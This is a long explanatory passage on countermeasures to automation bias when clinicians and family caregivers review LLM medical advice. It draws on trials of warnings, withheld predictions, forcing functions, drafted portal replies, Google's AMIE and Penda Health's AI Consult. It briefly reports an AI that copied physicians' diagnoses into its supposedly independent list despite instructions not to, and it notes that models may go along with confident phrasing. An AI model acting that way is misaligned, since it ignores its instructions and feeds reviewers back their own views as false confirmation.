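*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, tested such a warning. It reports a second trial by the researchers who had found that planted errors misled trained physicians. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the vignettes contained deliberate, serious errors. The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, as a reminder that it is fallible, along with a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light for each piece of advice.

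Three LLMs set the light's colour by rating their confidence in the advice. The trial's registration lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 was rating its own model's advice. The light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if all three models were 100% confident, and orange otherwise.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%, ratings of 95, 90 and 40 turn the light red because they average 75. Ratings of 100, 100 and 60 average about 87, so the light is only orange, even though one model's rating is well below 85.

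Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The preprint's abstract reports a single average for all six vignettes, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the three with flawed advice. If it all did, the gain on those three would be about 15 points, or more if the lights also led some physicians to reject correct advice in the other three. But the warnings may instead have made physicians think harder about every case. The researchers planned to compare results by colour, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

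The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. The warnings helped physicians who had access to partly wrong advice, but the trial doesn't show whether those physicians did better than they would have without AI, because it had no such comparison group.

An accuracy figure could even mislead a caregiver, because test questions usually contain all the relevant facts, some of which a caregiver's question often leaves out. The models in Bean and colleagues' trial did much worse when ordinary people asked the questions. A daughter who reads "90% accurate" above an answer about her father's knee would probably trust the answer too much.

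#### When the models share an error

A traffic-light warning works only if at least one of the models detects the problem. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of errors. If they miss them independently, all three will miss the same error 0.8% of the time. If they all miss the same errors, that figure rises to 20%, and the second and third models add nothing.

Models can make the same mistake for several reasons. If the daughter doesn't mention her father's kidney disease, all three models may rate ibuprofen as a good choice. Different companies also train their models on much of the same public text, so the models can learn the same misconceptions.

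A confidently worded error may also mislead the models that check it. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports on a study of misleading prompts. One of the researchers suggests that training rewards models for going along with confident phrasing, so they treat it as a sign that a statement is correct. Countermeasures reduced the problem but did not remove it.

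*Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* describes an error shared by several LLMs, which gave plausible answers about a patient's cough but missed a basic contradiction in the order of events. Some recommended stopping a medicine that could not have caused the cough. When several AI agents debated the case, the results improved if an agent assigned to check the timeline joined early enough. A model may therefore be more useful as a checker when it has to answer a specific question, such as "Did the cough start before the medicine?", than when it only has to rate its confidence.

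Schoening did something similar at home when she gave both ChatGPT and Claude her husband's MRI report. A caregiver has a good reason to call somebody if two chatbots disagree, but she learns much less if they agree, because she probably gave both the same incomplete description.

### Withholding doubtful advice

Selective prediction withholds doubtful output instead of marking it with a red light, so the reviewer can't follow any wrong suggestions that are withheld. Developers have usually assumed that when output is withheld, she will decide as well as she would without AI.

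Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. Patients could have any combination of the three, or none. Each clinician handled three cases without AI, then six with it. One group always saw the AI's scores for all three conditions. For the other group, the AI withheld scores that were likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

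The table shows the results for the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented about 14 treatments for every 100 decisions where the patient did not need one. But it did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments when the AI deferred to them, about the same as when it misled them and significantly more than when they worked without it.

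The overall benefit is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. The statistical tests compared each AI condition with the unaided one, not with each other, so the improvement from 50% to 55% could be partly chance. The unaided cases also always came first, and clinicians may have missed more toward the end of the 20-minute survey because they were getting tired.

Clinicians may have missed the treatments because they took the lack of an AI score to mean that the patient did not have the condition. They had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this, but may have forgotten or not fully understood. Another possible explanation is that the scores still on the screen drew their attention. If the AI gives heart failure a high score and shows no score for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily.

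Experience with clinical decision support may reduce automation bias. Clinicians who had never used it missed a share of needed treatments that was 13 percentage points higher when the AI deferred than when they worked alone. For clinicians who had used it, the difference was only 2 points. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians.

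Selective prediction would probably help less in practice than it did in the experiment. Jabbour and colleagues already knew the diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and hide more correct ones.

Caregivers could misread an omission in the same way. If an app explains how to care for a sore knee but omits painkillers, the daughter may conclude that she can give any painkiller. The app should list what it has left undecided and whom to ask, for example "I can't tell whether ibuprofen is safe for him. Ask a pharmacist before you give it." Nobody has tested whether such a message would prevent the mistake.

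### Who should judge first

The evidence is weaker than one might expect for the common advice that a reviewer should form her own view before seeing the AI's answer. The advice assumes that the answer would otherwise anchor her judgment.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the 27 physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored only three points higher than the 43 who wrote their own first. That difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, though, the physicians who saw the AI's assessment first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

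The trial had no planted errors and the AI performed well on its own, so physicians who relied on it usually benefited. They might well have done worse with wrong advice, and the result therefore does not mean that seeing the AI first is safer. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with errors planted in some of the cases to find out.

The trial also found a drawback to having the physician go first, which is that the AI may copy the physician's answers. In the 58 cases Everett and colleagues examined for this, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The researchers had instructed the AI to disregard the physician's answers, but it did not always do so.

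A reviewer who tells the AI what she thinks may get her own opinion back and take it as confirmation. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, raise the same concern about patients who tell a chatbot which diagnosis they favour. It also applies to caregivers: a son who writes "Mum has another urine infection, what should I do?" makes the chatbot less likely to suggest another cause.

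The best solution for a caregiver is probably to write down her own view first, on paper, and leave it out of the chat. This takes about a minute, and physicians who went first in Everett and colleagues' trial spent about 57 seconds longer on each case, though that difference could be due to chance. A caregiver who has written "he seems much worse than yesterday" will find it harder to overlook an answer that treats the problem as minor. She should still tell the chatbot what she has seen, because it needs facts such as "he fell twice this morning," but she can leave out opinions such as "it's probably just his new shoes."

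### Forced pauses and required reasons

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes a person think about it. Doctors and pilots used checklists for this purpose long before AI advice existed.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an influential early test of the idea with AI. In the study, 199 adults recruited online looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it.

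When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient to replace only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for participants given a forcing function. Those given a forcing function also followed fewer of the wrong suggestions (48%, compared with 64%). The three forcing functions worked about equally well. Participants with no AI answered the same questions correctly 49% of the time, so the forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

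With the forcing functions, participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time across all questions, including those where the AI was right, compared with 56% without them. They did better when the AI was wrong but barely better overall, which implies that they did worse when it was right. A rough calculation from these averages puts that drop at about five percentage points, from 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also criticises forcing functions for reducing reliance on correct advice. The trade-off may be worthwhile when a chatbot tells a caregiver to wait, but not when it correctly tells her to go to hospital.

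People also tend to dislike the designs that protect them from automation bias. Participants rated the system as more complex when a forcing function made them pause, and those who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An app company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably remove the pause.

Forcing functions may also help least when people most need help. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys mental effort. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, forcing functions significantly improved performance against wrong suggestions only for people with a high need for cognition. A method that depends on effort is also unlikely to work well for an exhausted caregiver, although being exhausted is different from disliking mental effort.

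Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They were especially ineffective for participants with a low need for cognition. Forced delays have also failed to help people find rare targets in visual searches.

A related countermeasure requires the reviewer to write down why the advice might be wrong before accepting it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, appears to credit Buçinca and colleagues with showing that this works, but none of the three designs they reported asked for reasons. The method is still plausible, and its advantage over a pause is that it gives the reviewer something to do. Asking the daughter "What about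 Dad could make this wrong?" might prompt her to think of his kidneys, whereas she might spend a 30-second wait checking her messages. But if she doesn't know that kidney problems can make some painkillers unsafe, she could answer the question conscientiously and still give him the ibuprofen.

Compulsory pauses are also unsuitable in an emergency. An app that makes a parent wait 30 seconds or type a reason before it shows the instruction to call an ambulance could do serious harm.

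### General warnings

The easiest countermeasure is a one-sentence warning that the AI can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments on a simulated medical task. Participants sorted tissue samples by whether they had more dark cells or light ones, which people can do well without help. An AI gave an answer for each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong about the ten samples with 40% dark cells and right about the other 50.

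In the first experiment, each of 175 students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. Students warned that it was wrong 20% of the time copied fewer of its errors than students who read nothing about its accuracy, but the difference was significant only for the last five of the ten misleading samples. The warning didn't seem to make students less accurate when the AI was right.

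Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. Their data don't support this very well, because the two wordings did not differ significantly when compared directly. Choosing the wording that mentions errors is still reasonable, since it takes no extra effort.

The students who read nothing gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, when the true figure was 17%), yet they copied the most errors. Like Skitka's students, they knew the system could fail but often missed its errors.

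The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased. The warning made participants less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes after the researchers had switched the AI off. This matters for caregivers because a father who has wrongly learned from a chatbot that a certain kind of cough is harmless may go on believing it long after he stops using the chatbot.

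The third experiment added a group that sorted the samples without AI. Participants who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than this group, even though they could easily have judged the evidence in front of them. A caregiver usually can't see that a medicine is unsuitable, so a general warning gives her even less to act on. If she reads the same warning under every answer, she will probably stop noticing it.

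### Training

Training teaches reviewers how AI systems fail and how to question them. The best evidence on its limits comes from the same group's first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which planted errors misled physicians who had received 20 hours of training. The second trial's registration required at least 10 hours of training, and physicians who saw warnings still did better than those who did not, so training had left room for improvement. Neither trial compared trained physicians with untrained ones, so we don't know how much training helps, if at all.

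Medical schools are starting to teach students about automation bias. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot in a web application built for the exercise. The paper reports that there is still little research on automation bias at this stage of training. Older research on diagnosis, which Buçinca and colleagues review, suggests that using a checklist or taking a time-out when making a decision improves doctors' accuracy more than teaching them about bias beforehand.

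Training also solves only part of the problem. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a reviewer needs not only to be present but also to have the knowledge to judge the advice, room to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. A course can teach some of that knowledge, but it won't give more time to a care worker who has eight visits to make.

A care agency could reasonably require a few hours of training, but few relatives will take a 20-hour course. Although this is also untested, relatives with only half an hour would probably learn more from a pharmacist explaining which common medicines are dangerous for the person they look after than from a talk about how LLMs work or about automation bias. The daughter, for example, needed to know that her father should avoid ibuprofen.

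### A second check by a pharmacist or nurse

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one missed, if the two do not miss the same ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pieces of advice are wrong, and a daughter and a pharmacist each check everything and catch 60% of the errors. The daughter misses 20. If the pharmacist's misses are independent of hers, the pharmacist catches 12 of those 20 and eight remain. If they miss the same errors, all 20 remain.

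Skitka and Mosier's crews fell into the second group, because both people were watching the same display. A pharmacist is more likely to be independent. She has training that the daughter lacks, and if she dispenses the father's prescriptions, she can see that he is prescribed blood pressure tablets. A nurse on a telephone advice line typically works through set questions, which can bring up facts that a caregiver wouldn't think to mention. None of the experiments above gave reviewers a pharmacist or nurse to phone, so the case for phoning one rests on reasoning.

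Whichever clinician is on call, if the daughter calls only when she has doubts, she won't call about the 20 errors she misses in the example, because she didn't doubt them. A fixed rule works better, such as calling before giving him any medicine he hasn't taken before, though it leads to more calls.

She should also describe her father, his illnesses and his medicines before she mentions the chatbot's suggestion, so that the pharmacist's first answer is independent of the AI.

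Second checks take time, and not every family can get one. A pharmacist may be busy or closed, and a nurse who can't see the patient may send him to hospital to be safe. The pharmacist's record may also be incomplete if the patient buys some of his medicines elsewhere.

### The countermeasures compared

| Countermeasure | Tested on | Effect | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | 72 physicians with LLM training | Scores rose by 7.6 points, but the effect on wrong advice alone is unclear | False reassurance when the models share an error |
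| Withholding wrong advice | 259 hospital clinicians | 55% correct, against 50% with wrong advice and 62% without AI | Missed 42% of needed treatments, against 31% without AI |
| Forming one's own view before seeing the AI's | 70 physicians | 82%, against 85% when the AI went first; could be chance, and no planted errors | The AI may copy the reviewer's view |
| Deciding first, waiting or clicking to see the advice | 199 adults choosing food | Followed 48% of wrong suggestions, against 64% | Less use of right advice; similar methods failed in a later experiment |
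| Requiring reasons | No direct test among these studies | Unknown | Time and effort |
| General warning | 616 people in three experiments with an invented disease | Copied fewer errors, but still made more than people without AI | Almost none, but people may stop noticing it |
| Training | 44 and 72 physicians, with no untrained group | Did not prevent errors; size of any benefit unknown | 10 to 20 hours |
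| Pharmacist or nurse | No direct test among these studies | Unknown | Waiting, unnecessary calls, incomplete information |

### A routine for family caregivers

The routine below takes a few minutes. Nobody has tested it as a whole, or tested any of its steps on family caregivers. The label "Tested" means that an experiment on people other than family caregivers supports the step.

| Step | Tested or reasoned |
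|---|---|
| 1. Look for signs of an emergency, such as trouble breathing or a drooping face. If you see any, call an ambulance before you ask a chatbot anything. | Reasoned |
| 2. Write down on paper what you think is wrong and how soon the person needs help. | Tested on adults choosing food, with mixed results for similar methods since |
| 3. Describe the person to the chatbot, including age, illnesses, medicines and what has changed. Leave out your own guess. | Leaving out the guess: tested in part, since an AI often repeated physicians' views. The rest: reasoned |
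| 4. Remind yourself that the answer may be wrong. | Tested on members of the public, with a small benefit |
| 5. Ask what about this person could make the advice dangerous, and read the warnings on the packet. | Reasoned |
| 6. If the chatbot leaves part of your question unanswered, treat that part as still open. | Reasoned, from clinicians who missed more treatments when an AI deferred to them |
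| 7. Call a pharmacist, nurse line or doctor before giving a new medicine, or if the chatbot tells you to wait and you are still worried. Never start, stop or change a prescription medicine without a clinician's approval. Describe the person before you mention the advice. | Reasoned |
| 8. Decide when you will check on the person again, and what would make you stop or call for help. | Reasoned |

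## How clinician review works in daily practice

A caregiver who asks a clinician for a second opinion may receive more AI advice, now approved by the clinician. When a daughter writes to her father's doctor, an LLM may draft the doctor's reply. Google has tested a system in which an AI interviews the patient and a doctor later signs off on its conclusions. A clinic network in Kenya uses software that gives clinicians feedback on their own decisions during the visit. The clinician makes the final decision in all three arrangements, but how much time and information she has varies widely.

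### Approving drafted replies

Many clinics let patients and families write to them through a portal, which is a secure website or app linked to the medical record. When a message arrives, the software passes it to an LLM, sometimes with parts of the record, and shows the clinician a draft reply. She can send the draft, edit it or write her own.

Physicians have little time to review AI-drafted replies. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, an average of 36 seconds each. Some messages need only a glance, but a doctor can't read a question about knee pain, read the draft reply and search the record for kidney disease in that time.

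*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated messages or real ones without identifying details. Raters often judged the drafts to be at least as informative and clear as clinicians' own replies. But in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. The drafts were longer than clinicians' replies, and measurements did not consistently show that they saved time, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

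This much editing suggests that clinicians read the drafts, but not that they check the medical content. A doctor can shorten a draft and add a friendlier greeting without checking the dose. Omissions are probably the hardest errors for doctors to catch, as they are for families. As drafts improve, doctors will probably use more of them and change less, which gives them fewer chances to notice a mistake.

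Researchers have commonly measured how long the drafts are and how much clinicians change them, but neither measure shows whether patients were better or worse off.

When a caregiver sends a message, the model also has to identify who is writing about whom. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of GPT-4 on portal messages from patients aged 12 to 17 and from the adults with access to their accounts. When an adult had written the message, GPT-4 identified this 76% of the time. It disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for in fewer than 1% of cases. Even a rare disclosure could do harm if, for example, a mother found out from a reply that her daughter had arranged treatment privately. A caregiver can help by opening with a sentence such as "I'm writing about my son, who is 14."

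### Signing off an AI consultation

AMIE is Google's experimental AI system for medical consultations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that interviews patients by text but leaves all personal advice to a doctor.

The system asks about symptoms, past illnesses and medicines, lists possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to choose between them. It then summarises the patient's answers and invites the patient to correct the summary. During the interview, a separate AI agent screens each of the system's replies and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. Afterwards, the system writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A doctor later sees the note, the draft and the full transcript on one page. She can edit the note and the message, then either send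 the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

In the study, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario took place three times, once with the AI, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians also had to withhold advice. Twenty experienced doctors reviewed the results without knowing who had conducted the interview, and 19 other doctors judged the quality.

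The reviewing doctors sent the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. The AI had asked about 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues note that even a good clinician would not ask about all of them. But the gaps matter for review, because the transcript a doctor signs off doesn't include answers to questions the AI didn't ask.

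The independent doctors judged that the reviewing doctors' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in four scenarios and made them worse in 13. Edits improved the human clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 10 to 12 of 60 scenarios. This may be partly because the AI's diagnoses were better to begin with, so edits were more likely to make them worse. The reviewing doctors were more useful in improving follow-up plans and correcting details the AI had got wrong.

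The independent doctors considered the final decision appropriate in only half of the AI's scenarios. In another 43.3%, they thought the reviewing doctor had not edited the message properly, and in 6.7% there was too little information to send one. These ratings may be harsh, because the reviewing doctors had no special training for the task and could not contact the patient themselves. The reviewing doctors may also have edited for billing or record-keeping, which the independent doctors were not judging.

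Review took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text, although the consultation times came from an earlier study. Reviewing was still tiring, probably in part because the AI's notes were long. Because the patients were actors, the study has no data on patient outcomes. The study gives some support for letting an AI system conduct the interview, but little evidence that requiring a doctor's approval corrects the AI's diagnostic errors.

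### Software that comments on the clinician's decision

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, checks the officers' work during each visit.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks a patient's record while the clinician is writing it. When she finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which replies in under three seconds on average. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which she can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts her, and she has to acknowledge it before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged. If she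 changes it, the software checks again.

Penda learned that the timing of the check matters. It first tried checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

In the 2025 study, Penda randomly assigned 57 clinicians to have AI Consult and 49 to work without it. Together they handled almost 40,000 visits. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the software rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Their visits were also longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

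The physicians rated written records, and AI Consult led clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, but only about 39% answered. Among them, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the software did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

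#### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), focused on patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the software and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

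According to ReachMD, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the software and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. But epocrates reports that reviewers who did not know which clinicians had used the software found that those clinicians wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose sounder treatment plans.

Better decisions may not have changed the outcome because about 98% of patients did well either way. If the two groups were about the same size, each had roughly 100 treatment failures. Preventing one in ten would have meant about ten fewer failures, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

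A 14-day count could also miss benefits that take longer to appear. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that, because of the software, she referred a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment, and the child may need surgery. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such benefits occur.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's comments evidently does not always protect clinicians from automation bias. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of an LLM tool used this way in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, the same number as in Penda's network. The tool's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but it made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits, most often about medicines. Clinicians followed the harmful advice fully or partly in 59% of those visits, or about 46 of every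 1,000 visits overall. A follow-up found that no patients had come to harm.

### How review gets worse

Clinicians may review less carefully when there are many items to check, even if nobody has decided to relax the review. During Penda's 2025 study, AI Consult produced 155,450 responses for clinicians who had access to it, about seven or eight per visit. Most did not interrupt anyone, but each red alert could draw the clinician's attention away from the patient.

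Too many alerts lead to alert fatigue. In early tests, AI Consult raised red alerts whenever the clinician had left out parts of the patient's history. The alerts were often reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to drastically change how they took notes. Acknowledging one alert could also trigger the next before the clinician had finished typing. Penda fixed this fault and raised the threshold for red alerts.

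With a higher threshold, the software flags fewer real problems. Korom and colleagues compared the final colour for each part of the visit with the physicians' ratings. The figures include clinicians who could not see the colours, because the software also ran in the background for them.

| Final colour | Records with a diagnostic error | Records with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
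| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours are informative, but the physicians judged that a third of the treatments with a green tick still contained an error. A clinician who reads green as "safe" and stops checking could make an omission error.

Clinicians who are forced to acknowledge an alert may still not act on it. At the start of the study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, and showed each of them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% for clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% for those who could not.

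Rankings like these can also reward clinicians for obeying wrong alerts. One clinician complained that AI Consult flagged injections in red even after the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. A clinician should ignore that alert, and doing so should not lower her ranking.

Speed targets can also undermine review. Visits took about three and a half minutes longer with AI Consult, so checking adds more than an hour a day for a clinician who sees 20 patients. If a manager demands the same number of visits as before, clinicians can most easily save time by dismissing the alerts. The risk may be greater for drafted replies and AI consultations, because clinics are likely to buy them to save time.

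#### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on AI may also get worse at the work needed to check it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards.

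The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Doctors may also have used AI for the patients they were most worried about, which would leave lower-risk patients in the group without it. A group of doctors who never used AI over the same months would have helped rule out some of these explanations. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but one study of this kind cannot establish that AI caused it.

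Doctors find more adenomas while using AI. The same review describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the detection rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it. Loss of skill therefore matters most when the software is unavailable or misses something, which is also when a reviewer is most needed.

Penda's clinicians may have become more skilled. The share of visits in which the software's first response on any topic was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but did not fall among the others. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes, but the clinicians may also have learned what to type to avoid an alert. Taking the software away for a few weeks and rating the clinicians' decisions would help show whether their skills had improved.

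AI that comments on a clinician's decision may preserve skill better than AI that makes the decision, because the clinician still has to do the work first. A doctor who has spent two years approving AI-drafted replies has had less practice at asking what a message leaves out. Both points are plausible, but none of these studies tested them.

### How to tell whether review is real

The override rate, the share of AI advice that clinicians reject or change, is the easiest figure for an organisation to collect, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafted replies are wrong, and two doctors each review all of them and change 50, giving both an override rate of 5%. One doctor changes exactly the 50 wrong replies, while the other changes 50 at random and catches two or three errors.

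Reviewers may make few edits because the AI's text is good or because they aren't reading it, and they may make many because they check carefully or simply prefer shorter sentences. Penda's managers knew that an unresolved alert was just as ambiguous, since the clinician might not have seen it, might not have read it, or might have had good reason to disagree. They therefore also examined the alerts and found that most were sound.

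Running the software silently for some clinicians, so that it records alerts without showing them, helps a clinic measure whether the alerts change what clinicians do. At Penda, clinicians who saw the alerts left about as many unresolved as clinicians who did not, which showed that the alerts were changing very little. Penda could not have learned this from the override rate alone.

Time per item helps to expose the worst cases, since a doctor who approves a 300-word reply in five seconds has not read it. Longer times are harder to interpret, because a message can stay open on the screen while she does something else. A better sign of careful review is that she spends more time when there is more to check. At Penda, clinicians with and without AI Consult took about equally long when the software responded only a few times, and the difference grew with the number of responses.

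Planted test errors measure how often a reviewer catches a mistake, which is what the organisation most wants to know. The software mixes a few drafts with known errors into the reviewer's normal work and blocks them from reaching a patient. Some should contain a wrong dose and others should omit a warning, because a doctor who spots one kind of error may miss the other. The test should also include correct drafts, to count how often the reviewer wrongly overrides them. A clinic can try the method in a test inbox outside the live records, such as the one in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*.

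A handful of planted errors is too few to judge an individual doctor. If she catches eight out of ten, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about half to more than 90%. Combining the results for a whole team is fairer, and doctors are more likely to accept the tests if their manager doesn't use them to discipline anyone.

In a blind re-review, a second clinician judges a random sample of cases without knowing what the first decided. The second clinician should see the original record, because an AI summary may repeat the AI's omissions. In Penda's study, two physicians rated the same record in 1,387 cases, and their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence, but a difference across hundreds of cases can still be informative.

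An LLM could re-review every case cheaply. Ratings of Penda's records by GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model agreed with those of independent physicians at least as well as the physicians' ratings agreed with each other. The models' ratings also showed larger benefits from AI Consult than the physicians' did, possibly because clinicians had learned to write notes that satisfy an LLM. A model from the same company may miss the same errors as the software it is checking, so people should still review part of the sample.

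#### Reports from families

In *Artificial Intelligence in Family Nursing*, Honda, Itoh and Kubota (2026) propose a policy under which health organisations track family complaints and the responses to them, along with adverse events and records of overrides. Families see what happens after the visit, which none of the other measures capture. The proposal does not test whether these measures work.

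Incident reports can show how review failed. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the 2025 study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult. In three of the seven, the software had raised an alert that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and acted on it. In one of these three cases, an infant died. The software had recommended oxygen, but the alerts were not yet reliably visible, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them. In three other cases among the seven, the software missed the problem.

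None of the 12 reports described harm caused by the AI's advice, but such reports, like Utah's audits, depend on somebody noticing the harm. The harmful advice in the study of 16 Kenyan clinics led to no known injuries, so incident reports alone would probably have missed it.

Families may be satisfied even when care is poor. At Penda, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. The first group may have been pleased to get the antibiotic they had hoped for. A clinic should therefore ask specific questions, such as whether the patient took the medicine, what happened next and whether the advice contained any errors about the patient. If the patient cannot answer, the clinic should ask the caregiver.

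### Why short trials cannot show the effect of months of use

The main period of Penda's 2025 study lasted seven weeks, and the 2026 trial enrolled patients for twelve. Reviewers may behave differently after a year, for better or worse. In the first month of the 2025 study, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, which could have been chance, compared with 12.7% in the following weeks. Stopping after that month would have missed most of the benefit, and twelve weeks could likewise be too short to detect a later decline.

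Wang and Baiocchi separate several effects that an ordinary trial combines. In a hypothetical example, four groups of doctors make the same kind of decision six months after a clinic introduces an AI system.

| Doctors' use of the AI system | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never used it | 70% |
| Use it today for the first time | 80% |
| Have used it for six months | 74% |
| Used it for six months and lose it today | 65% |

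The immediate effect is a gain of ten percentage points, from 70% to 80%. The habituation effect, from getting used to the system, is a loss of six points, from 80% to 74%. Doctors who keep using the system therefore do four points better than those who never had it. The skilling effect is that doctors who lose the system do five points worse than those who never had it. A one-day trial would measure only the ten-point gain.

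Even a longer trial can overstate the benefit of AI if each doctor uses it for some patients and not for others. After six months, a doctor's skills may have faded so much that her decisions without AI are right only 65% of the time. If her decisions with AI are right 74% of the time, the trial would report a gain of nine points. The real gain would be four points, because she would have been right 70% of the time if she had never used AI.

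Wang and Baiocchi recommend a study design in which some clinicians always have the system, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Even this design assumes that clinicians do not influence each other, but one clinician at Penda said that AI users' better notes had affected colleagues who did not have the software. Companies also update their models, so after a year it may be hard to tell whether the clinicians have changed or the AI has.

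A clinic can keep measuring without waiting for a perfect trial. It could repeat the planted-error test every few months and occasionally have clinicians work without AI on test cases, where a mistake would not harm anyone.
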